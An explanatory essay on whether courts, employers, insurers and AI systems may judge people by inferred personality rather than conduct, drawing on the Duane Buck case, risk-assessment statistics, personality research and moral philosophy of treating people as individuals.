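# Whether AI may judge people by personality rather than conduct

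## What does it mean to judge someone by conduct or by personality?

Courts, employers and insurers judge people partly by what they have done and partly by what they seem to be like. A judge might read a defendant's list of convictions and also hear that the defendant is impulsive, and an employer might check an applicant's references and also give a personality test. Computer programs now do much of this work by turning criminal records, questionnaire answers, recorded interviews or driving data into scores. People also ask language models, the systems behind chatbots, what sort of person somebody is. Whether a decision about someone may rest on a personality inferred by such a system, rather than on what the person did, is a moral question with a large technical part. Much of the confusion about it comes from a few loosely used words, most of which appear in an American murder case.

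In 1997 a Texas jury had to decide whether to sentence Duane Buck to death for killing his former girlfriend, Debra Gardner, and her friend Kenneth Butler. Texas allows a death sentence only if jurors find that the defendant is likely to commit violent crimes in future. Buck's own lawyers called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who concluded that Buck was unlikely to be violent again. But Quijano's report, which Justice Alito quoted in a 2011 statement on the case, listed race among seven "statistical factors", along with others such as past crimes, age, sex and employment. The entry read "Race. Black: Increased probability." The jury sentenced Buck to death. Twenty years later, in *Buck v. Davis*, the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that Buck's lawyers had failed him by presenting this evidence. "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are," Chief Justice John Roberts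 wrote, as Liptak (2017) reported in *Citing Racist Testimony, Justices Call for New Sentencing*.

The line has become a slogan against judging people by anything except their acts. But "who they are" covers group membership, traits a person cannot change (Roberts refers in his next sentence to an "immutable characteristic") and, in ordinary speech, character. Character is neither a group nor obviously fixed, since an impulsive man of twenty may be cautious at forty. The reasons against counting Buck's race therefore do not automatically apply to a score for conscientiousness.

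Roberts's slogan also doesn't describe what Texas had asked the jurors to do. Johnson notes in *Buck v. Davis from the Left* that the Court itself said they had to make "a predictive judgment". Even if no one had mentioned race, Buck's sentence would still have depended on what the jurors thought he might do later. Someone could fully accept the slogan and still not know whether a court may consider a personality test.

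A finer sorting already existed. Monahan (2006), in *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment*, went through the facts that researchers use to forecast violence and put them under four headings:

- **What a person is:** age, gender, race and personality. In a Swedish study, boys whom raters found restless and poor at concentrating at thirteen were five times likelier than other boys to face arrest for a violent crime by twenty-six.
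- **What a person has:** a diagnosis. Psychiatric patients with an alcohol or drug disorder were 2.7 times likelier than other patients to commit a violent act within several months of leaving hospital.
- **What a person has done:** earlier crime and violence. In a long-running study in Cambridge, England, males with seven or more convictions had a 90% chance of another.
- **What others have done to the person:** a violent or neglectful childhood, for instance. Boys in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who grew up with little supervision and a lot of conflict at home had more convictions as adults for crimes against people.

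These figures come from different groups over different periods, so they can't be used to rank the headings against one another. They also don't show causes. Monahan defines a risk factor as something that correlates with an outcome and comes before it, so restlessness at thirteen can be a risk factor without causing the outcome. Quijano said much the same when he testified in another Texas case, calling his factors "strictly correlation".

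Monahan, who thinks only prior criminal conduct should count at sentencing, classes personality with race and age as part of what a person is. But he classes psychopathy, which he describes as a cluster of traits including manipulativeness, lack of empathy and impulsivity, as something a person has. Impulsiveness therefore falls into both categories, as temperament and as part of a disorder. The categories are useful for sorting evidence, but it would be a mistake to rely on them for more than that.

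### Conduct, traits and inference

From here on, "conduct" means particular acts by a person that others can check and dispute. For example, Buck went to Gardner's house with a rifle and a shotgun. Witnesses can confirm that, and a defence lawyer can challenge them.

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in certain ways. Psychologists most often describe personality by the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry, anger and low mood). A questionnaire scores each person on a scale for each trait, and most people score near the middle rather than fitting a "type". The Big Five describe ordinary variation, not illness, but Monahan cites work by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues suggesting that measures of normal personality could help forecast violence among psychiatric patients, perhaps in place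 of measures of psychopathy.

Personality inference means drawing a conclusion about someone's traits from other data. Buck's case includes something close to an example, unrelated to race. An officer reported conduct when he testified that Buck was laughing during his arrest. According to Howe's *Court condemns use of race-based testimony in sentencing*, Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in 2017, described the evidence of Buck's "complete lack of remorse" as overwhelming. Here the laugh and other behaviour have become evidence of a state of mind. Concluding that Buck is a callous man would go one step further, to a claim about personality. Each step requires an assumption about how inner life shows in behaviour, and people may laugh because they are callous, in shock or drunk.

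Software makes the same inferences from less evidence. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes hiring tools that assess applicants' personalities from one-way video interviews, or from a game that records how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Popping the balloon is conduct too, but it matters to the employer only for the trait it is supposed to reveal.

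### Predicting, condemning and burdening

People tend to call three different acts "judging" a person. One is predicting behaviour, which means estimating the probability that the person will do something. Another is passing a verdict on character, which means holding that the person is good or bad in some respect. The third is imposing a burden, which means taking away or withholding something, such as liberty, a job or an affordable insurance premium.

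A fact that lowers someone's predicted risk can also make their conduct worse. Researchers built the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, one of the tools Monahan reviews, from the files of people in Canada who had faced serious criminal charges. Its twelve items cover all four of his headings and include age and separation from parents before sixteen. One item is whether the offender injured the victim of the latest offence. An injury *lowers* the estimated risk, because in the data offenders who had injured their victims were less likely to be violent again. This may be sound as a forecast, but it would be absurd to judge an attacker less harshly because the victim got hurt.

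A state can also impose a burden on someone without blaming them. Virginia lets courts confine some sex offenders in a mental hospital after their prison terms end. Before release, the state scores prisoners on a four-item tool that covers previous sex offence charges or convictions, age at release, and two facts about the victims. A score of four or more leads to a full evaluation. Monahan reports that between mid-2003 and mid-2005 officials scored 921 men and women convicted of such offences, and 56 reached the threshold. The attorney general sought commitment in 42 cases, and by January 2006 the courts had ordered it in 22, with three cases still open. The forecast started the process, and other people decided the outcome. In legal theory blame played no part, because civil commitment concerns only future conduct, but the 22 still lost their liberty. A clinic could use the same forecast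 to decide whom to offer treatment first, without anyone losing anything.

Buck's trial mixed all three acts. Quijano offered a probability. Roberts, as Liptak quotes him, took the report to mean that being black made Buck "more deserving of execution", which is a verdict. The jury then imposed the heaviest burden, a death sentence. Distinguishing the acts matters because answering a complaint about one often does not answer complaints about the others. Suppose a program marks a job applicant as unreliable. Evidence that the program forecasts absences well answers the complaint that it is wrong about her, but does not show that she deserves the description or that the employer may turn her away because of it.

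### Legitimacy

Whether the employer may do so is a question of legitimacy, meaning whether a decision-maker is morally entitled to decide about a person on a given basis. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, asks whether it is morally justifiable to use machine learning or other automated methods at all in a given setting. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) distinguishes legitimacy, which concerns whether a system should have power over people, from fairness, which concerns how the system's owners should exercise that power. The question of legitimacy therefore comes first. The textbook chapter also uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief in an institution, which institutions need. That sense is better kept separate, because a company can win public trust through good advertising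 without being morally entitled to make the decision.

A basis for judging people must serve the purpose of the decision, but accuracy alone does not make it legitimate. In the chapter's example, a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if applied with perfect consistency, the rule is arbitrary, because sneaker colour has no bearing on who will win. Monahan lists race among the factors that do correlate with violence, while citing studies that suggest differences in economic well-being may explain much of the gap. Yet in 2000 Texas gave up its defence of another death sentence, that of Victor Saldano, in whose trial an expert had counted Hispanic ethnicity as a sign of danger. The state conceded because its attorney general accepted that the use of race had "seriously undermined the fairness, integrity or public reputation" of the process, not because of the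 statistics.

Whether a decision is legal is a separate question from whether it is morally acceptable. The law in many places lets private companies make badly reasoned decisions, according to the textbook chapter, which draws on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. Few people would accept an employer choosing between applicants by flipping a coin, even where no statute forbids it. The law sometimes comes to reflect a moral objection, as with the European Union's ban on AI systems that predict crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

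Statistical fairness compares how a system treats groups, for instance whether it makes mistakes about them equally often. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no gap, people could still object to locking somebody up for a crime that has not happened. He takes no side on that objection, but says equal error rates would not resolve it. Similarly, even if the balloon game misjudged men and women, or Black and white applicants, equally often, Narayanan would still say that it demeans people to make their livelihood depend on performing for a machine.

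### Correlation, AUC and base rate

Most disputes about personality scores are nonetheless disputes about accuracy, and three measures recur in them.

Correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two things move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 or −1 (perfectly, in the same or in opposite directions). In a hypothetical group of 200 new employees, 100 score high for conscientiousness and 100 score low. After a year, 60 of the high scorers and 40 of the low scorers are still in the job. Because the two groups are the same size and half of all the employees stayed, *r* is the difference between the two shares, 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. An employer who hires hundreds of people might find a correlation of that size useful. But a firm that hired only high scorers would have turned away 40 individuals who would have stayed.

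AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose two people who reoffended had risk scores of 8 and 5, and three who did not had 7, 4 and 2. Pairing each person who reoffended with each person who did not gives six pairs. The score ranks five of them correctly and gets only the 5 and the 7 the wrong way round, so the AUC is about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. An AUC of 0.83 therefore does not mean that 83% of the people with high scores will reoffend.

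The share of flagged people who will become violent depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the group. For example, a test that flags 70% of the people who will become violent and 30% of those who will not has an AUC of 0.70. In a group of 1,000 where half will be violent, it flags 350 of them and 150 others, so a flag is right 70% of the time. In a group of 1,000 where only 100 will be violent, it flags 70 of them and 270 others, so a flag is right about 21% of the time. The test's error rates are the same in both groups, but the second group has far more harmless people who can be wrongly flagged.

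Capital juries have this problem even without a test. *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence* (Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham, 2013) followed 115 men convicted of aggravated murder in Oregon, where jurors answer the same question about future violence as in Texas. The juries had expected violence from 78 of them. Over an average of fifteen years in prison, 12 of the 115 committed an assault that caused at least moderate injury, or three or more assaults of any kind. The share was about one in ten whichever way the jury had answered, so juries were wrong about 90% of the time when they predicted violence and right about 90% of the time when they did not, which is no better than tossing coins. Many of the men whom juries thought dangerous went to death row, where tighter confinement may leave fewer chances for an assault, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, if Texas is anything like Oregon,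 the safest forecast about Buck in 1997 was that he would hurt nobody in prison, whatever his race or temperament. Twenty years later, an opinion piece in The ALI Adviser described him as a model prisoner without even a minor infraction.

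## Can conduct and personality be told apart?

Suppose a juror at Duane Buck's trial had looked only at what Buck did at Debra Gardner's house. That one night seems to bear on the decades afterwards only if something about Buck lasted. A sceptic can build on this to argue that nobody ever predicts from conduct alone:

1. Nobody can observe a personality trait directly. People learn about traits only through behaviour.
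2. Past behaviour predicts future behaviour only if something in the person persists.
3. Whatever persists in a person and shapes behaviour is personality.
4. Every prediction from conduct is therefore a prediction from personality.

If this is right, an employer who rejects a convicted thief is doing the same thing as one who rejects someone with a low honesty score, and nobody can consistently accept one and object to the other.

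Many psychologists would accept the claim about observation. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, suggests that the field may come to treat personality as "a latent construct only indirectly indicated through behavior", meaning that researchers infer it but never see it. But while claims about personality need evidence from conduct, conduct can be established without any claim about personality. For example, an investigator can establish that someone committed several thefts without deciding whether that person is dishonest.

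The claim about persistence has exceptions, because sometimes what lasts is a person's circumstances rather than something in the person. A woman who was late for work last Monday because her only bus is unreliable will probably be late again next Monday. She would stop being late if she moved house. If all consistency were like this, people would look consistent only because they keep returning to the same surroundings. Fleeson and Law (2015) tested that possibility in *Trait enactments as density distributions*. They brought 97 people into a laboratory for twenty hour-long sessions each, and 183 observers rated their behaviour. Each person's overall pattern was still highly consistent, with correlations of about 0.80. So the sceptic is usually right that something in the person lasts.

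But behaviour can have lasting causes other than personality. A carpenter who has hung a hundred doors well will probably hang the next one well because she knows how, whatever her temperament. Knowledge, physical strength and addiction are all lasting causes too. If the sceptic calls all of these "personality", the word covers much more than traits, and the sceptic's conclusion is true only by definition.

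### Evidence and route

Even when a trait causes behaviour, a forecaster can predict that behaviour without identifying the trait. In Monahan's Cambridge example, men with seven or more convictions were very likely to get another, whether the cause was impulsiveness, drink or the neighbourhood.

The sceptic's argument runs together two questions. One is what evidence goes in, which may be the person's own acts or something else, such as a face or an age. The other is what route the reasoning takes. It can go straight from the evidence to the expected behaviour, or it can go through a claim about what kind of person this is. The answers can combine in four ways:

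| | Straight to the behaviour | Through a claim about personality |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own acts | She missed three shifts last month, so she may miss some next month. | She missed three shifts last month, so she is irresponsible, so she may mishandle cash. |
| Other features | She is nineteen, and drivers of that age crash more often, so she may crash. | She has a hard face, so she is aggressive, so she may quarrel with customers. |

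A system can avoid judging people by personality and still not judge them by conduct. An insurer that charges a nineteen-year-old driver more because of her age makes no claim about her character, but it also ignores how she drives.

One can test whether a forecast depends on a judgment of personality by removing the claim about the kind of person and seeing whether the forecast still has any support. Without "irresponsible", a worker's missed shifts still suggest more missed shifts, but they no longer suggest anything about how the worker will handle cash. This test is harder to apply to software. A hiring tool that reports a conscientiousness score openly relies on personality, but a program that turns a video directly into a hiring recommendation may estimate something like a trait along the way, and an applicant cannot find out whether it does.

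### Signs and samples

Psychologists who study hiring make a similar distinction between signs and samples. A sign is evidence of an underlying trait or ability that the employer hopes will produce good work, while a sample is a piece of the work itself. In 1968 Paul Wernimont and John Campbell complained that employers used tests as "signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways" (quoted in Smith 1991, *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*), and wanted them to use samples of behaviour instead. They advised employers to search an applicant's history for examples of what the job requires and, if there were none, to set up a simulation.

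Smith describes a 1972 study in which maintenance mechanics at a food-processing company did four job tasks, including repairing a gearbox and aligning a motor, and took written tests of mechanical understanding and general ability. Performance on the tasks correlated with supervisors' ratings of the mechanics, but none of the written tests showed a statistically significant correlation. Tests that resemble the job do not always predict performance, however. In another study, three tests for sewing machine operators closely copied the real work, but their correlations with the operators' earnings were all close to zero.

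Two studies of admission tests give some reason to doubt that a sample of conduct predicts later conduct only by revealing personality. In *Admission testing for higher education*, Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro (2018) studied psychology applicants at a Dutch university, who read two chapters of a first-year textbook and then sat an exam on them. Among the 2013 applicants who enrolled, exam scores correlated at 0.49 with first-year grades. The researchers expected the scores to reflect cognitive ability and qualities such as conscientiousness, but they found no link with cognitive ability and only some signs of a link with anything else, mainly students' belief in their own competence at tests. An earlier study of medical applicants, which they review, did find a link with cognitive ability but none with the Big Five personality traits. The medical tests were not very reliable, however, so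 the study could have missed a weak link.

"Sign" and "sample" describe how someone uses a piece of information, so the same act can be either. For example, the balloon game that Narayanan describes would be a sample rather than a sign if the job involved popping balloons.

The sceptic has a better reply, which is that anyone reasoning from one act to another must first decide which acts are similar. One missed shift obviously resembles another, but a stolen purse and a false expense claim seem similar only to someone who already has the idea of dishonesty. I think this is right, and it shows where the distinction between conduct and personality fails. For nearly identical acts in nearly identical settings, a trait adds nothing. Funder makes this point about very narrow traits, noting that it explains little to say that a man who dominates business meetings has a tendency to do so. But when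 the acts are less alike, predicting one from another depends on there being a trait broad enough to connect them.

### How consistent are people?

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people's behaviour was much less consistent across situations than his colleagues assumed. His *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004) looks back on the dispute. If sociability is a broad trait, a boy who talks more than others at dinner should also be more inclined than others to join in games. But when Theodore Newcomb collected daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp in 1929, he found an average correlation of only about 0.14 between their behaviour in one situation and in another. Mischel also coined the mocking term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between traits measured by questionnaire and behaviour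 measured in some other way.

The main reply was that single acts are the wrong thing to look at. Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that psychologists should average a person's behaviour over many occasions, because, as W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate* explains, the ups and downs around someone's usual level tend to cancel out. A standard formula in psychological testing, the Spearman-Brown formula, shows how much difference this can make. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at *r*, the average over *k* situations should correlate with the average over another *k* similar situations at

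*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With Newcomb's figures, *r* = 0.14 and *k* = 21, the answer is about 0.77. So a boy's average at one camp could be a good guide to his average at the next, even though his behavior in any one situation is a poor guide to his behavior in another.

Averaging helps much less in predicting a single act. On the same assumptions, average behaviour over 21 situations correlates with behaviour in one new situation at only about 0.33. However many situations were averaged, the correlation could not exceed the square root of 0.14, or about 0.37.

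Funder thinks correlations of this size should be taken more seriously. He points out that correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 are about as large as some of the best-known effects of situations on behaviour, and are enough to get a yes-or-no prediction right 65 to 70% of the time. Such predictions would still be wrong about roughly one person in three.

Fleeson and Law's experiment supports both sides. People's overall patterns were stable, but behaviour varied more within each person than between people. Mischel thinks some of this variation is characteristic of the individual. One man may bully his subordinates and charm his bosses while another does the reverse, and a single score for aggressiveness would make them look identical. When he and Philip Peake observed college students in classrooms, dormitories and the library, conscientiousness varied a lot between types of situation but was stable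 within each type. It is less clear how reliable such patterns are. Funder cites an analysis in which general tendencies had a stability of about 0.80 and individual patterns only about 0.30.

All this favours predicting directly from past acts when the circumstances are alike, and predicting from a trait when the record is long and varied and the question is how someone will behave overall. The worst approach, though a very natural one, is to infer a broad trait from one act and then use it to predict a different act in a different setting.

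### Are there any broad traits at all?

From the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used this research to attack the idea that most people have virtues and vices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reconstructs their argument, if most people were compassionate, or cruel, experiments would show them acting accordingly in very different situations. The experiments do not show this, so they conclude that most people have no such trait. In one experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. Doris and Harman, known as situationists, accept that people have "local" traits tied to narrow circumstances, such as courage when sailing in rough weather.

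Such experiments usually observe each participant once. They show that a situation can change what most people do, but not whether the same individuals would be the more helpful ones elsewhere, which is what a trait in the psychologists' sense requires. Laboratory results may also mislead. The encyclopedia describes a study of 219 security camera recordings of public aggression in three countries, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 91% of the time. (The average scene had sixteen bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened, so this is not proof of widespread compassion either.)

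Harman later took a milder position. In *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009), he denies that social psychology has shown that there are no character traits, and says only that it should make people less confident that traits obviously exist. He would still rather talk about virtuous acts than virtuous people. By contrast, the handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025) describes moral dispositions as fairly consistent across time and situations. Given the results on averages, I find it hard to believe that broad traits are an illusion. But even if Harman's original view were correct, it would not help the sceptic, because people's records would still predict what they do in similar circumstances, and there would be no broad traits for those predictions to depend on.

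### How people judge acts and character

Hartman, Blakey and Gray (2022), in *Deconstructing moral character judgments*, review how ordinary people make the two kinds of judgment. "She lied" describes one occasion, while "she is a liar" describes her whole life and warns of what she will do next. Establishing that someone lied is fairly easy, but whether she is a liar depends on her intentions and reasons, which are hidden. The two judgments can even conflict, since people consider beating one's wife a worse act than beating a cat, yet think the cat beater has the worse character.

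People also judge character by much more than acts. They tend to see baby-faced people as more moral and men with wide faces as less moral, and they have trouble separating coldness from immorality. But they revise judgments based on faces when they get more relevant information.

Johnson, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Predictions from Uncertain Moral Character*, studied how people predict one act from another. In one of their eight stories, a driver called Cindy hits a cyclist while going the wrong way down a one-way street, and participants estimate how likely she is to drive with an expired registration. Across the stories, people put the chance of a further misdeed at about 26% if the first act was innocent and 66% if it was malicious. When malice was possible but unlikely, they said 32%. Other participants' estimates implied that this figure should be about 36%, so people were not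 overreacting to mere suspicion. The result varied from story to story, and the study did not test whether such predictions come true. But the jump from 26% to 66% shows how strongly people expect character to connect acts as different as running someone down and neglecting paperwork.

### Six cases

The table applies the two questions to six pieces of information that a court, employer or insurer might have. The examples are meant to illustrate the routes, not to show good inferences.

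| Information | What goes in | Straight to the behaviour | Through personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding conviction | Own act | Will speed again | Reckless, so will be careless at work |
| Questionnaire answer about temper | Self-description | People who give this answer make more claims | Hot-tempered, so will start fights |
| Face | Physical feature | Resembles past offenders, so will offend | Looks untrustworthy, so will steal |
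| Friend's arrest | Someone else's alleged act | People with arrested friends get arrested more | Keeps bad company, so is dishonest |
| Tone of an email | Own act, as a reader interprets it | Will write curt emails to customers | Cold, so will treat colleagues badly |
| Unpaid debt | Own act or a misfortune | Will miss more payments | Irresponsible, so will drive badly |

The speeding conviction is the clearest example of conduct, but it can still be used as evidence of personality. Many courts restrict inferring a person's character from an act, though insurers and employers are often free to do so.

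Whether a questionnaire asks about personality or conduct depends on its wording. "I have a bad temper" describes oneself, but "How many times did you hit someone last year?" asks about conduct, even if nobody can easily check the answer. According to *Measuring Failures Proneness*, some questionnaires that employers use to test honesty ask both how often applicants have misbehaved and what they think of misbehaviour.

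A face involves no conduct. A friend's arrest involves only the friend's conduct, and an arrest does not establish that even the friend did anything wrong. Choosing one's friends is an act, but if that choice is the evidence, it matters whether the person judged knew about the alleged crime and whether the "friend" is really a cousin or neighbour they did not choose.

The email is harder to classify. The applicant wrote it, and anyone can check the words, but "cold" is one reader's interpretation of them. The email is a reasonable work sample for a job answering customers' emails, but for a warehouse job it could only be a sign of the applicant's personality.

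A credit file shows the same unpaid debt whether the borrower spent the money on holidays or lost her job, and in both cases the failure to pay looks like conduct. A lender may be right to expect more missed payments from both borrowers, since unemployment can last as long as a character trait. But "irresponsible" describes only the borrower who went on holiday, and an insurer who sees only the debt cannot tell the two apart.

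## Does prediction from personality deny a person's freedom to choose?

Suppose an insurer could tell those two borrowers apart with a test that reliably identifies irresponsible people, and that irresponsible people do crash more often. Nobody could then complain that the insurer had misread the debt, but some people would still object to the higher premium. In 1979 the legal scholar Barbara Underwood explained why no improvement in the test would satisfy them. She separated objections to a forecast's accuracy, which better data can answer, from objections to its legitimacy, which apply even to forecasts that are nearly always right.

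The most important objection to legitimacy here concerns autonomy, a person's capacity to make choices and to shape a life by them. When a parole board keeps a man in prison because he will probably reoffend, it also takes away a choice that should have been his, whether to stay out of trouble. He might have proved the board wrong if it had released him, but now nobody can find out.

How much a forecast limits a person's chance to prove it wrong depends on what the decision-maker does with it. A driver who pays a higher premium can still drive for ten years without a claim, and a fair insurer will lower her premium as her claim-free record grows. A rejected job applicant can prove herself somewhere else, unless every other employer uses the same test. It makes no difference whether the forecast is based on conduct or personality. If a parole board keeps a prisoner in custody, he loses the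 chance to show that he would not have reoffended after release, whether the board relied on his five earlier burglaries or his answers to a questionnaire.

### Trusting people until they act

Other versions of the argument start from respect. Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1977 that detaining someone on an actuarial prediction (one based on how often similar people have done something) is unjust however accurate the prediction, because it "denies his claim to equal respect as an individual". Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, quotes him alongside two philosophers who say more about what respect requires. Alec Walen holds that a state must normally presume its citizens to be law-abiding. Antony Duff (1998) called this a "presumption of harmlessness" and argued that nobody may call a person dangerous until "by his own criminal conduct he constitutes himself as having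 such a character".

Duff accepts that the statistics may be right, and that an observer who knows them may think it very likely that a certain man will turn to crime. But for Duff, belonging to a high-risk group is part of the situation in which the man decides, and the decision remains the man's own.

In a later article, *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?*, Duff (2013) works out what this trust involves in practice. If he asks a stranger for directions and the stranger pulls out a weapon, he will feel insulted, because he gave the stranger no reason to do so. Locks and burglar alarms are not insulting, since they normally hinder only people who are already trying to break in. Airport checks are acceptable if they are not too burdensome and everyone goes through them. Checks on selected groups are harder to justify, and showing that a group is more dangerous on average is not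 enough. Duff would even have courts set the same bail conditions for everyone facing the same kind of charge, adjusted for what each can afford, instead of estimating how likely each defendant is to flee.

By this standard, a state may not treat a man with no convictions as dangerous because he scores high for impulsiveness, or because of his age, his address or a friend's arrest. Duff would let the state treat someone as dangerous only because of that person's own crimes, so personality is one of many things he rules out. He does think a crime can justify a judgment of character.

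Jorgensen points out that if a conviction defeats the presumption, the presumption cannot explain what is wrong with using risk scores at sentencing, where everyone has already been found guilty. Duff partly fills this gap in a later article, where he argues that once offenders have completed their punishment, other citizens must again presume them innocent of future crimes, even though he admits that this trust will often be misplaced and that some people will become victims as a result. He therefore rejects locking people up after their sentences end, as Virginia does with some sex offenders, unless a mental disorder has radically impaired their capacity to act rationally. He tests the idea against the case of Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, and leaves open whether Norwegians could ever be expected to take him back.

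The argument also applies less to employers and insurers than to the state. Duff is describing what people owe each other simply as citizens. When they deal with one another as merchants, bankers or doctors, and so become more vulnerable to harm, he thinks they may ask for assurances of trustworthiness. He also accepts that a state may refuse a gun licence on evidence that the applicant might misuse the weapon. A pharmacy choosing someone to look after its stock of opioids could argue that a personality test is such an assurance. The presumption of harmlessness would not rule out the test, though the pharmacy would still have to show that it works.

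### Does being predictable make someone less free?

Amit Pundik, a legal philosopher, ties the objection to free will. A court that convicts someone assumes that he acted freely. Pundik argues that if the court also reasons that he probably committed the crime because people with his characteristics tend to, it treats the crime as something those characteristics produced, which contradicts the assumption it needs in order to blame him. Pundik is mainly concerned with proof of past crimes at trial, but the same conflict could arise wherever someone both predicts an act from a person's characteristics and condemns the person for it. It would not arise for an insurer who sets a price without blaming anyone.

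People are often both predictable and free. If an honest woman finds a wallet, her friends can be almost certain she will return it, and nobody thinks this makes her less free. She might well be hurt if they had no idea what she would do. Pundik's argument depends on the view that free choices cannot be predicted in this way, which many philosophers reject. Jorgensen also doubts that merely predicting an offence shows disrespect.

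Jorgensen suggests a different fault, recklessness, which requires no theory of free will. It is reckless to harm someone deliberately based on a belief that a little more information could easily overturn. The belief must be "resilient", meaning that hardly any new fact consistent with the present evidence would push confidence below the level needed to justify the harm. More serious harms require more resilient beliefs.

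In the earlier example of the new employees, an employer who knows only that an applicant scored low for conscientiousness would put her chance of staying a year at 40%. That estimate is not resilient, because it would rise sharply if the employer learned that she had spent nine years in her last job. An employer who knew about the nine years first would have much less reason to revise the estimate after learning the test score. Jorgensen thinks that statistical evidence alone can never be resilient enough to justify harming someone. This counts against many personality scores, but only because they provide little evidence, and a single conviction from twenty years ago may provide just as little.

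### What it takes to treat someone as an individual

Many people would say more simply that the employer should treat the applicant as an individual. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that this is compatible with generalising about people. He develops the point in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), a law review article about the use of race by American governments. He says people are individuals in a morally important sense because they are autonomous. They can reflect on their desires and choose among them, and over the years their choices make their lives and characters partly their own.

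Respecting someone as an individual then has two requirements. The first, which Eidelson calls the character condition, is that anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her life by her own choices, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. The second, the agency condition, is that judgments about what she will choose must not belittle her capacity to make the choice for herself.

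Eidelson compares breaking the character condition to judging a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the raw materials. One of his examples is the writer Anthony Walton, who was a mild-mannered English major but described how strangers saw him as a black man they could not tell apart from a notorious murderer. Judging people by their conduct can also break the condition. In another of Eidelson's examples, an employer rejects a job applicant over his criminal record and ignores what he has done since, despite obvious evidence that he has reformed.

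The condition requires people to take more into account, never less, so it allows them to use statistics. Eidelson imagines a graduate school that treats having found a mentor among one's professors as a sign of initiative. Professors respond more readily to white men who approach them, so other applicants need more initiative to find a mentor. A committee that refused to consider race or sex would misread the evidence about each applicant's character.

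Initiative is a personality trait, or close to one, and Eidelson thinks the committee ought to judge it accurately. He takes the same view of Harvard College, which rated applicants on personal qualities such as courage and kindness. Asian American applicants got lower ratings, and Harvard attributed much of the gap to others, such as school counsellors who may have written them weaker letters. If that is true and these qualities matter for admission, Eidelson says, respect for the applicants may require Harvard to correct for the bias. His version of the autonomy argument can therefore favour judging people by character, provided that the evidence reflects choices they have made.

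Few personality tests collect that kind of evidence. A man who became calm by spending years learning to control his temper could get the same score as one who has been placid since he was a baby. A score based on a person's face reflects none of their choices. On Eidelson's account, an employer could still use the questionnaire, but not in place of relevant facts in the applicants' files about how they have lived.

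*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly 2018) explains the agency condition with the example of a man at a party who expects the author to pick up a baby because she is a woman. If he believes that biology forces women to love babies, he assumes she has no say in the matter, but if he believes only that women generally love babies, he leaves open that she may choose not to. Similarly, an employer who says "six in ten people with this score leave within a year" allows that this applicant may be one of the other four, while one who says "she's the type who can't stick at anything" does not. Using a bare probability can therefore respect a person's agency better than using a vivid description of her character, even though the description sounds more individual.

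Beeghly thinks that someone who meets both conditions can still be wrong to judge people by type. Her main example is a man on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and thinks that the protesters are degenerates. His judgment is vile even though he meets both conditions. He can't get off to find out how they have lived, and he doesn't belittle their capacity to choose, because he believes that they chose to act as they do.

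The words "reasonably available" cause a more practical problem for automated decisions. Beeghly points out that what is reasonably available depends on what it costs to get. An employer with ten thousand applicants could say that it can afford a cheap personality test but not an inquiry into the choices each applicant has made. The protection would then be weakest where companies have the most reason to automate. But the employer can't use this excuse if it asked for the applicants' work histories and has software that could read them.

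### Punishing people for a forecast

In *Beyond “Fairness”*, Sabera (2025) uses Eidelson's conditions to argue against using risk scores in criminal justice, including those from COMPAS, which asks defendants about their pasts and how often they feel discouraged. She combines the conditions with negative retributivism, the view that only the guilty may be punished and never more than they deserve. Suppose a burglar deserves two years in prison and a judge adds a third year because a program rates him likely to reoffend. He is guilty of the burglary, but the third year punishes him for something he has not done. Sabera says this fails the character condition because the punishment no longer rests on his past choices alone. She says it also fails the agency condition because a man with violent impulses can also reflect on them and control them.

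She would keep such predictions out of policing as well as punishment. Governments could still use algorithms to look for the causes of crime and plan long-term policies, for instance on education and poverty.

Sabera accepts that it would be wrong to kill the young Hitler, or even to lock him up, solely because of what he might do later. Yet she allows the state to detain people in rare cases when their own actions suggest that they are about to do grave harm, arguing that posing such a danger can be a kind of desert. That defence is too broad, because if being dangerous were enough to deserve detention, an accurate score for dangerousness would be enough too, whether it came from a criminal record or a personality test. Her point that many legal systems already treat preparing for an armed robbery as a crime is stronger, because a man who has done that deserves punishment for the preparation.

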